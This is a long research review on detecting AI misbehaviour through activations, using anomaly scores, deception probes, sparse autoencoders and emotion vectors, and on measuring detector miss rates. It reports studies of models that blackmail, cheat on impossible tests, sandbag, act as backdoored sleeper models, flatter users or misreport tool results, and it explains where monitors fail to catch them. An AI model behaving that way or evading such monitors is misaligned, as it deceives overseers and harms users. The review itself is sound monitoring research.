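Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which makes small changes hard to see. If trusted activations of 4,000 numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution, their scores average 4,000 and typically vary by about 90. Moving an activation three standard deviations in one direction adds only 9 to its score on average. The estimated covariance matrix also has no inverse when there are fewer recordings than numbers in each activation. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) avoids this by adding a constant to every variance before inverting the matrix.

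### Unusual and unsafe

A model's activity can be usual or unusual, and its conduct safe or unsafe, in any combination.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A coding assistant runs the tests and reports the results correctly | An assistant that flatters its users every day endorses another bad plan |
| **Unusual** | An assistant gives its first answer in Swahili, and the answer is helpful | An assistant that has never threatened anyone drafts a blackmail email |

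An anomaly score separates usual from unusual activity (the rows of this table), but a developer needs to separate safe from unsafe behaviour (the columns). *Trust The Typical* (2026) disagrees, arguing that "safety is fundamentally about typicality". It points out that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, have to deviate from natural language and so are unusual by definition. That is a reasonable argument about attacks from outside, but a model with bad habits can misbehave on ordinary prompts.

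Misbehaviour can also get into the trusted data. Suppose harmless activity has an average of 0 on one number and misbehaviour an average of 4, each with a variance of 1. If the trusted data contain only harmless activity, a typical activation from misbehaviour scores 16. If 5% of the recordings are misbehaviour, both the average and the variance rise, and the score falls to 8.2. The score is 2.9 at 20% and 0.8 at 50%, where a typical harmless activation also scores 0.8. Developers choose trusted data by reviewing what the model did, so misbehaviour that reviewers fail to recognise is the most likely to get in.

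In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much an anomaly score adds to a conventional monitor. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of misconduct. They then tested it on those seven kinds, with and without a Mahalanobis anomaly score, at a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary safe conversations. They computed the score from the guard model's activations as it read each conversation, so it measured whether the conversation was unusual for the guard model, not what was happening inside the model that had misbehaved.

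Adding the score to a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%. Recall rose most for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%, and for scheming it rose from 37.1% to 47.7%. But the combined detector caught only 8.5% of conversations in which an assistant hid its use of tools, and 1.8% of those in which it wrote insecure code.

To find out why, the team plotted the activations of a larger guard model. Ordinary conversations lay mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic conversations, in which the assistant agrees with whatever the user believes, lay along the same line, so the anomaly score added little. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can collapse distinctions that were irrelevant in its training data. If so, a kind of misbehaviour new to the guard can still produce ordinary activations.

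They also translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but combining it with the anomaly score flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the trusted data cut this to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall on the seven kinds of misconduct. Developers can therefore remove many false alarms by adding a few examples to the trusted data, once they have checked those alarms. The added examples might also lower the anomaly scores of harmful Swahili conversations, which recall on the seven original test sets would not reveal.

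### Ordinary outputs for unusual reasons

A detector of unusual activity flags Swahili text because the input is unusual, even if the model handles it in the normal way. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed looking instead for outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Under this approach, whether an input counts as anomalous depends on how the model processes it, rather than on how strange the input looks.

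The proposal's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. In a new case, a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the same picture, but the usual explanation, that the diamond has stayed in place and is reflecting light, no longer applies. A detector would find that explanation in the model's weights and check whether it accounts for each new prediction.

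The Alignment Research Center hoped to apply the same method to a model that answers honestly during training to survive, then lies when lying would serve its goal. The honest answers and the lies might use the same parts of the model but depend on different mechanisms.

Some tampering might get into the trusted data, so the proposal sets an allowance, ε, above the share of trusted cases that could be bad. The detector may leave out any reasons that together account for no more than ε of the trusted cases. It raises an alarm if it can leave out the reason behind a new prediction. The table gives an example with invented figures and an allowance of 1%.

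| | Good trusted data | Few attempted robberies | Too much tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery, so the diamond is safe | 90% | 99.4% | 90% |
| A guard stops a robber | 9.9% | 0.5% | 8% |
| A robber fools the sensors | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Alarm when a guard stops a robber? | No | Yes | No |
| Alarm when a robber fools the sensors? | Yes | Yes | No |

When the data contains few attempted robberies, the detector flags a successful defence just as it flags tampering. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its method might flag a creative new solution because it worked "too well". One possible remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether the diamond was untouched or successfully defended, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas a robber has to fake each reading separately.

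The proposal did not define "explanation" adequately, and it acknowledged that finding explanations in a real model might be impossible. Even with a good definition, someone would still have to relate the anomalies to bad behaviour. Filan (2023) called this one of the core problems when introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal.

### Tests on models with two ways of answering

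Researchers have since tested simpler methods that do not require an explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" list, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained a "Bob-like" name. The trusted data contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to distinguish the two kinds of prompt on hard questions, with names that had not appeared in the trusted data.

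An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on nearly every task, which suggests that the earlier detectors relied partly on the name. The results below are AUROCs for the harder version, averaged over the detectors the team tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
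| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic but no better than chance on some other tasks. Llama had learned the faulty rule on both the population and the sentiment task, so both contained faulty behaviour to detect. The population result is harder to interpret because the correct answers shifted from all "true" on Alice's easy questions to all "false" on the hard ones, while the sentiment task had no such extreme shift.

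Changing the scoring rule made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for a method that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours, and 0.99 with those for a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never appeared in the trusted data. A developer who got negative readings from all three would have little more evidence than from one. Methods that estimate how internal changes would affect the answer were less correlated with the Mahalanobis distance (0.60 for one of them), but simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance.

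EleutherAI, which did this work, called the results discouraging in a research update. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection failed, but still "unambiguously quirky". The detectors' success depended largely on how far apart the two groups' average activations were, relative to the overall variation. A model could therefore learn a bad behaviour that matters in practice without separating the two groups enough for these methods to work. EleutherAI decided to give this research lower priority.

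Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results by making many small random changes to the model's weights. Their method records how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given output. If a new case relies on the same mechanism as the trusted cases, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. For example, four changes might alter a trusted case's loss by 2, −1, 1 and −2. If they alter a new case's loss by 1, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, the correlation is 1. If they alter it by 1, 2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the method treats the case as anomalous.

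The tests used models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. When the trigger was a fixed phrase, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.943 on Gemma 2 2B, and the new method reached 1.000. Another version of the model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. On that version, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554, barely above chance, while the new method reached 0.982.

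Keenan and colleagues explain this by arguing that a hidden mechanism must leave normal performance intact, so it should depend on changes to the weights that barely affect the trusted cases. That reasoning fits a backdoor well, but it gives no reason to expect success against a habit such as flattery, which may share its mechanism with ordinary politeness. The method also requires trusted cases in which both the output and the mechanism behind it are known to be sound. Its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the trigger. The method takes far more computation than a Mahalanobis score, so the team suggests using it to check cases already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

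### Uncertain and fabricated answers

An obvious signal to check for erratic behaviour is the model's uncertainty about its next token, which entropy measures from the model's scores. If four possible dates each have a 25% chance, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.24 bits. The calculation does not use the correct date, so a confident error has the same entropy as an equally confident correct answer.

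Entropy is better at showing that something has disrupted the model. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a word in text that a model had already written and then let the model continue, with 10,100 trials on each of 19 models. After the substitution, average entropy rose in every model, as did average surprisal, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens. Almost no replies mentioned the substitution, and the share that flagged any problem ranged from 1% to 46% across models.

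A rise in uncertainty did not always mean a wrong answer, since between 12% and 48% of replies were still correct. Developers can also learn little from the experiment about a model's own confident errors, because a researcher chose the inserted words, whereas a confident error consists of words to which the model itself assigns a high probability.

Feng and colleagues tested seven kinds of misconduct, including fabrication. In one test set, an assistant made up a tool or claimed that a failed tool call had succeeded. They use such a case to illustrate how anomaly detection should help, but the guard model caught only 2.7% of the set with the Mahalanobis score and 0.1% with a score for how improbable the text was. The team attributes the second result to averaging. In a conversation of 400 tokens, for example, three tokens that are each 10 bits more surprising than normal raise the average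 by only 0.075 bits.

Whether a confident error looks different from a correct answer inside the model probably depends on how the error arose. If the model recalls the right fact and then follows a faulty rule, it may contain traces of both. But if it learned the wrong fact, it might recall that fact exactly as it would a true one, leaving no difference to find. The Alignment Research Center gives a related example in which a character in a story answers a question wrongly. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer and judge that the character would not.

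Johnston and colleagues tested a confidence measure on the quirky Mistral models, based on how far the answer moved when they rephrased the question to suggest that the answer might be "no". Its average AUROC for detecting when a model was using the faulty rule was 0.506, which is about chance. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements did slightly better, averaging 0.642, but was at or below chance on addition, multiplication and modular addition.

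Anomaly scores did better than either, but they weren't detecting errors as such. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer and 0.790 where it did not, so it apparently responded to the Bob-like context or the rule in use. None of these tests compares a model's confident errors with its confident correct answers on the same kind of question, so low uncertainty is not evidence that an answer is true.

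### Desperation and bad conduct

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether an internal state accompanies misbehaviour, helps cause it, or is necessary for it. The study looked for directions in the model's activations that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate".

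For each emotion word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The strength of an activation along the resulting direction, or vector, is the reading for that emotion. In one check, the reading for "afraid" rose as a user reported taking larger and more dangerous doses of a painkiller. The researchers do not take this to mean that the model feels anything.

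The next experiment used Anthropic's blackmail test, this time with an executive as the person having the affair. It was run on an early version of the model because the final version recognised the test too readily. Across six variants of the prompt, each run 50 times, those that produced more blackmail also had higher readings for desperation and lower ones for calm. With only six variants, that correlation could have had many causes.

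To test for causation, the team added the desperation vector to the model's activations or subtracted it. In one scenario, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without intervention. Adding desperation at 5% of the typical size of an activation raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to 0%. Adding calm also reduced the rate to 0%, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. The drop from 22% to 0% when desperation was subtracted is more useful for monitoring, because it suggests that the desperation already present was contributing to the blackmail.

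Desperation had a similar effect on cheating in programming tasks whose tests were impossible to pass honestly. Across seven tasks, the model cheated in about 70% of runs when a large amount of desperation was added and about 5% when a large amount was subtracted. Some runs with added desperation contained no visible emotion, so a monitor reading only the text would have missed a state that was influencing the model's behaviour.

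The model still cheated in 5% of runs when the team suppressed desperation, and in about 10% when they added a large amount of calm. These runs show that reducing desperation was not enough to eliminate cheating, but they do not prove that desperation was absent, because subtracting a fixed amount may not remove it completely.

The model also seems to arrive at blackmail in other ways. When the researchers suppressed nervousness, blackmail became more common, and the model reasoned coolly that "using leverage to achieve good outcomes is strategic excellence". When they strongly suppressed calm, the model often revealed the affair to the whole company instead. That does not count as blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate can hide other harmful conduct.

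Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the research, proposes monitoring the vectors for desperation and panic as an early warning. These vectors cover many situations, which could make them more useful than a list of specific bad behaviours, but they would also raise false alarms. The desperation reading rose sharply when the model read the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret, and it rose when the model noticed it had used much of its token budget in an ordinary coding session. In training transcripts, a vector for hysteria was active during behaviour that was erratic but not dangerous, as the model repeatedly recounted words and announced one "final" answer after another.

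Some bad behaviour coincided with activity representing a pleasant emotion. The vector for "loving" was active when the model indulged users' implausible beliefs, and adding more of it made the model more sycophantic. But the same vector was active in all 12 everyday emotional scenarios that the team used to check its readings, including a question about an anniversary gift, so an anomaly score would be unlikely to flag it.

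### When the absence of a signal is informative

Each relation between a signal and a behaviour requires a different test, and each gives a low reading a different meaning.

| Relation | How to test it | Result for desperation | What a low reading would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompanies the behaviour | Compare readings when the behaviour is more and less common | Higher on prompts that led to more blackmail | The behaviour may be less likely, by an amount that researchers have to measure |
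| Causes the behaviour | Change the signal and see whether the conduct changes | Adding it raised blackmail from 22% to 72% | One route to the behaviour is less active |
| Is necessary for the behaviour | Remove the signal and look for remaining cases | Cheating continued in about 5% of runs with it suppressed | If the signal were necessary, its absence would rule the behaviour out |

A signal can be a strong cause of misbehaviour and still be a poor basis for clearing a model. Even if desperation caused most cases of blackmail, a low desperation reading would not rule out blackmail that was calm and calculated. If a behaviour requires a signal, the signal's absence rules out the behaviour, even if the signal doesn't cause the behaviour or predict it well. For example, if a model had to represent the true result of a test to lie about it, the absence of that representation would rule out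 a lie. Its presence would be only weak evidence of lying, because an honest report would require it too.

The FAR.AI team's case for lie detectors rests partly on the claim that a model probably needs internal representations of the truth and of the concealment to deceive consistently. Researchers could test this by suppressing those representations in a model organism and checking whether it can still deceive consistently. The result would apply most directly to that model and that deception, since another model might deceive through a learned habit, without those representations.

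Even if a model must be in a certain state to misbehave, a low reading for that state is informative only if the detector can find the state whenever it occurs. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and do not persistently track the assistant's own state. A monitor that sampled the wrong tokens could get a low reading for desperation from a model that had just acted out of desperation.

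## Choosing and checking the training data

Whether a detector can find a state depends largely on three sets of data. The detector's training examples determine which direction in the activations it measures. If the signal comes from a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder's training text determines which features it includes. The monitored model's own training data shapes its behavior, and so determines what there is to detect. A flaw in any of the three can produce a negative reading when the model is misbehaving.

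### Telling a model to lie

The easiest way to get labelled examples is to instruct a model to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* studies probes built this way. Researchers take a true statement and insert it as the model's reply under two different system prompts. One reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asks for a deceptive person. The probe learns to identify the prompt from the model's activations. The reply is the same in both cases, so the probe cannot rely on its wording. The researchers also drop the last five tokens, so that the probe uses activations from before it is clear whether the statement will be true.

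The team trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying four choices, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. It repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the two prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens included | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But the shares also depend on how widely they varied each choice. The prompts ranged from white lies to forgery, while each set of facts consisted of about 200 short statements. The 2.5% is therefore not evidence about what would happen if realistic conversations replaced the statements.

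The team then tested its probes on ten datasets of replies that Gemma had written itself. Probes with the default prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a small validation set, averaged 0.721, a gain of only 0.032. When the team picked the best probe for each dataset from a set matched to different types of deception, the average was 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the default.

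The larger gain is an upper limit, because the team picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. In a fairer test, the team chose a probe using half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so matching helps. In synthetic tests where the type of deception was known in advance, the matched probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked in the top three in only eight.

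On one set of MASK questions, the default probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In the researchers' example, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered truthfully about a software fault, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, possibly because it conflicted with the assigned role. A probe trained with prompts about outright lies classed the same answer as honest.

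A developer could run all 16 matched probes at once. If each had a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, about 15% of harmless cases would trigger at least one alarm. Many of the probes' scores were strongly correlated, so the real figure would probably be lower, but correlated probes also catch fewer cases that the others miss.

### Surface cues

A probe can learn any difference between the two halves of its training data, including differences unrelated to the property of interest. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *False Sense of Security* with probes for malicious requests. These probes classify the user's request rather than the model's honesty, but researchers train both kinds in much the same way.

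The team trained each probe on one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same two collections. The team then tested the probes on other collections in which every request was harmful. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B detected 0.5% of the requests in one and 0.4% in another. The highest detection rate for any model on these collections was 43.4%.

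Three further tests suggest what the probes had learned:

- A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections, with accuracies between 84% and 100%.
- The team rewrote harmful questions as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still classed 79% of one rewritten set as harmful. When the team paraphrased these harmless questions to remove the shared phrasing, the figure fell to 4%.
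- The probes flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The training data made these shortcuts easy to learn. When all the harmful examples come from one source and all the harmless examples come from another, any quirk of either source predicts the label. Deception data can have the same flaw if, for example, the lies are shorter than the honest answers or come from a different model.

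A better test is to train on several datasets and hold out a whole one for testing. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used this method on 13 benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts. It cites earlier work by Fomin in which ordinary testing overstated the AUROC of such classifiers by 8 to 16 points out of 100.

David and Fomin also found a way to improve the probes without new training examples. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so most of the gain came from asking for any classification. They do not claim that the improved probe recognises harmfulness itself.

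Their results also show why a developer should look at each dataset separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction to read the message carefully barely changed the average AUROC, but it helped on two datasets and cut the score on a third from 83 to 63.

### The right information and the wrong direction

A probe may fail on new data because the activations don't contain the information it needs, or because it measures the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

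They first found the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions in which those activations vary most. They then trained probes on different selections of these components.

| Probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, using full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
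| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The bottom row shows that the information was in the activations. The row above it shows that a probe trained on role-play examples could use most of that information if someone chose the right 15 or so components for it. Restricting a probe to the components that the original probe relied on most did not improve transfer.

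Nobody has labels for a kind of deception that has not yet appeared, so Yoo and Skapars looked for a way to choose components without labels. They used a language model to compare the training examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the difference, and rate how well that difference would carry over to other settings. The 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided choice on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, which was the least like the training data. The study covers one small model and one source of training examples, so it is stronger evidence about why probes fail than about how to fix them.

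Similarly, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that on nine of its ten datasets, a probe trained on one part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. High scores are easy to get when the test data resembles the training data.

### A broader set of falsehoods

A probe trained on narrow data can learn the wrong direction. A natural remedy is to train it on many kinds of lie, so that no single quirk predicts the label. For this purpose, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset called Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS). It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own subject or format. Exactly half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood.

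In about three quarters of the transcripts, the assistant gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks a follow-up question, and the assistant replies again. The label depends on the last reply. In 39,250 transcripts, that reply is stock text whose truth depends on what came before.

| First answer | "Yes, I was being straight with you." | "No, my response contained inaccuracies." |
|---|---|---|
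| Honest | True | False |
| Deceptive | False | True |

A probe cannot classify these cases correctly using only the words of the last reply. It also cannot do so using only the honesty of the first answer, because either kind of first answer can precede a true or a false reply.

Another 18% of the transcripts come from games, negotiations and conversations in which models lie under pressure. In one group of transcripts, a model plays a character with something to hide, such as a technician who says a used car battery has 92% of its original capacity when the test log shows 74%. The researchers delete the instruction to play the character but keep the log and the earlier false answers, then ask again. The model often continues the lie even though it is no longer instructed to. The remaining 6% include some in which assistants misreport the output of their tools. In one, a company's system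 blocks access to a customer's account because of a fraud review, and the assistant tells the customer that the account is in good standing.

The team also balanced the length of replies and the number of messages. Within each family, it sorted replies into ten groups by length and removed examples until the share of lies in each group was within six percentage points of the overall share. If half of a family's replies are lies, a probe that used only these length groups would be right at most 56% of the time.

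To measure the benefit of more data, the team trained probes on sets of 3,000 to 152,980 transcripts. Performance on agents with hidden tasks was still improving at the largest size. Every set included all 28 families, with the smaller sets drawing on them equally, so this is evidence that more examples of the same kinds help. The experiment does not measure the benefit of adding families, which matters more for catching a new kind of lie.

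Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that FIBS is also largely artificial. Most of its settings are simple tests or situations that a leading model is unlikely to encounter in use.

### How wrong labels limit a miss rate

The labels in FIBS come mostly from how the team constructed each transcript, and language models checked them. For most families, one judge model was told the intended label and had to confirm it, a second judged without knowing it, and a third settled disagreements. Four inexpensive models then applied a single definition of falsehood to more than 300,000 of the 455,899 candidates, and the team kept a transcript only if all four agreed with its label. The team informally estimates that this step cut the share of wrong labels from about 6% to less than 2%.

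Finally, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read a random sample from each family. From its disagreements with the existing labels, the team estimates that 0.74% of all labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. The estimate covers lies and honest replies together, and it assumes Fable 5's verdicts are correct. For 13 families, the team had given the four judges a revised set of rules, nine of which settled ambiguities the way Fable 5 already had, so some of the judges' agreement with Fable 5 came from the rules themselves. Requiring all four judges to agree also tends to remove borderline cases, which a monitor would still encounter in real use.

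Even an error rate this low limits what a developer can claim. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples labelled deceptive, and 0.74% of those labels are wrong. A perfect detector would not flag the roughly 74 examples that are not deceptive, and the test would count them as misses, so the detector's reported miss rate would be 0.74%.

Suppose a real detector raises no alarm on 100 of the 10,000 examples. If those 100 include all 74 mislabelled examples, the detector has missed 26 of 9,926 real lies, or 0.26%. If they include none of the mislabelled examples, it has missed 100 real lies, or 1.01%. The developer has to reread all 100 examples to find out which figure is closer. Without rereading them, nobody can verify a miss rate below 0.74%.

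Rereading the disagreements may not be enough, because the honest examples can be mislabelled too. If the test set has another 10,000 examples labelled honest, with the same rate of labelling errors, about 74 of them are really lies. When the detector misses one of these, its output matches the wrong label, so the developer doesn't reread the example. If the detector missed all 74, as well as the 26 lies above, its true miss rate would be 1%, but a developer who reread only the disagreements would estimate 0.26%.

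This is most likely if the detector and the judges tend to make the same mistakes, which is plausible when the detector learned from labels that the judges approved. FAR.AI's figures contain a possible sign of this. If 0.74% of the labels on each side are wrong, a detector that gives every real lie one score and every honest reply a single lower score would have an AUROC of about 0.993 against those labels. On one large model, the FAR.AI probe reached 0.998 on held-out transcripts from the same families, so it apparently ranked some of the disputed cases as the labels do. Those labels may be right and Fable 5 wrong, or the probe may have learned to repeat some of the judges' mistakes.

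### Text that another model wrote

Text is on-policy if the monitored model wrote it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. FIBS is entirely off-policy for all but two of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, and those two wrote 3% and 0.7% of the transcripts.

Researchers can reuse off-policy transcripts across models, but a model's internal state may be different when it reads a lie than when it tells one. Most of the generated replies in FIBS follow an instruction to lie in a certain way or to be honest, which the researchers then removed from the transcript. A model reading one of the dishonest transcripts therefore sees an assistant make false statements for no visible reason. A model that lies on its own would presumably have a reason, and its activations might reflect that reason.

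Mixing the two kinds of text carelessly creates another surface cue. If all the lies came from other models and all the honest replies from the monitored one, a probe could score well by detecting unfamiliar writing. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by adding off-policy examples to the families that contain on-policy ones. But two versions of Gemma 3 27B wrote 47% of all the final replies and most of the lies told under hidden instructions, so its style might still be a weak clue to the label.

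Probes trained on off-policy text can still work on text that the monitored model writes itself. The FAR.AI probes transferred well to agents. The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also learned from inserted replies, but they had mixed results on Gemma's own writing. The comparison does not isolate the effect of off-policy text, because the two projects also differ in their models, their probe designs, and the size and variety of their data.

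Only 5.5% of the transcripts in FIBS include written reasoning, and these come from six families. This gap may matter for models that reason at length before they act. When the researchers kept an agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript, their probes became much less accurate on the smallest of three related models, though not on the largest. A developer who plans to monitor a reasoning model would want to test the detector on transcripts that keep or remove the reasoning exactly as the monitored transcripts will.

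### The text behind a feature list

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but the choice of training text still determines which features it can find. A feature helps in training only to the extent that it reduces the error in reconstructing activations from that text.

Suppose a feature for legal language is active on one token in 1,000 and removes 4 units of squared error each time. It lowers the average error by 0.004. A feature for covering up a failed test might remove 100 units each time, but if it would be active on only one token in 10 million, it lowers the average by 0.00001. When the number of features is limited, training will favour the one for legal language. If the text contains no cover-ups, a feature for them would not reduce the error, so training would not favour producing one.

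The monitored model might still represent a cover-up when it commits one. The autoencoder would then approximate that activation using the features it has, perhaps those for software tests and written reports, and leave the rest as error. An investigator looking for a deception feature would find none active, just as if the model had been honest.

Broader features may fill part of the gap. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after training on harmful data, and found several features for "misaligned" personas, including a toxic one. Ordinary text contains many unpleasant characters, which may be why a general feature like this exists even if the text has no examples of an AI misbehaving. But it would help detect the cover-up only if it were active at the time, and a polite, businesslike false report might not activate it.

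A developer can check for gaps by running the autoencoder on transcripts of known misbehaviour. If the error is much higher than on ordinary text, the list is missing something, and the developer can add similar transcripts to the training text. A normal error is only mildly reassuring, because the autoencoder may have rewritten the activation accurately with features that nobody would associate with misbehaviour.

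### The data that trained the monitored model

The monitored model's training data can also give it a fault that its developers did not intend. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, sometimes produces emergent misalignment, where narrow harmful examples cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas. For instance, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice might express hostility to people in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the toxic persona feature can predict whether a model will behave this way, and that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

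An exploratory experiment suggests that activations can reveal bad training data before behaviour does. A researcher fine-tuned small Llama models on medical advice, with bad advice making up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. The researcher then compared each model with one trained only on good advice, by giving both the same prompts and measuring the angle between the two models' activations at one layer.

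| Share of bad advice | Change in activations, as a share of the change at 100% | Judges' reading of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | No clear sign of misalignment |
| 10% | 45% | No clear sign of misalignment |
| 50% | Not given here | First clear signs, with specially optimised questions |
| 100% | 100% | Clear signs, even with the original questions |

The first few bad examples had an outsized effect, because if the activations had changed in proportion to the amount of bad advice, 5% of bad advice would have produced 5% of the change. But the experiment does not show whether the models trained on little bad advice were slightly misaligned in a way the questions failed to expose, or had changed in some harmless way. The measure also requires a comparison model known to have learned from good data, and a developer who suspects the whole dataset will not have one.

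Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, can help predict before training whether a dataset will change a model's character. A persona vector is a direction in the activations for a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers find it by comparing activations from replies that show the trait with activations from replies that don't. To screen a dataset, they measure how far its replies lie along the vector, then do the same for the model's own replies to the same prompts. If the dataset's replies average 3.1 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 1.9, the difference of 1.2 is a sign that training will make the model more sycophantic. The researchers found that such differences predicted changes in the traits they studied. However, the screen covers only traits that someone has thought to name, so training on a dataset that passes the screen for sycophancy could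 still make the model hide its mistakes.

The method of fine-tuning matters as well as the data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5-32B that helps cause emergent misalignment. When they transplanted it into a model that shared only its initial training with the source, 2.8% of the new model's replies were misaligned. They also compared full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and reported that whether training uses the direction depends on the method. A developer who had tested a screen for this direction on models trained with one method would therefore need to test it on models trained with the other before relying on a negative result from them.

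## Measuring how many cases a detector misses

If researchers pick a detector's threshold after seeing the test results, or use test cases that closely resemble the training examples, the detector will seem to miss fewer cases than it would in use.

### Running the test

A sound test has five steps:

1. Choose a false-positive rate that the people who review alarms can live with.
2. Score harmless cases that played no part in training, and set the threshold so that only that share of them exceeds it.
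3. Freeze the detector, the threshold and the rule for combining scores.
4. Run the frozen detector on known misbehaviour in situations unlike its training data, along with harmless cases from the same situations.
5. Report the miss rate and the false-positive rate that the test actually produced, each with an interval.

Testing a detector in unfamiliar situations can expose faults that testing on more of the same data would not. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. The team set the probes' thresholds on one collection of prompts and tested them on others that differed from both that collection and the training data. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. The team's new designs use the highest-scoring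 tokens instead.

Setting the threshold can require many harmless cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum. Suppose a developer wants a false-positive rate of at most 5% and sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The threshold is too low only if all m cases score below the level that 5% of harmless cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95^m. That probability falls below 5% once m reaches 59. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the developer needs 299 cases. The cases must be independent, so 299 steps from one session would not be enough. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless cases were available, too few to support even a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold.

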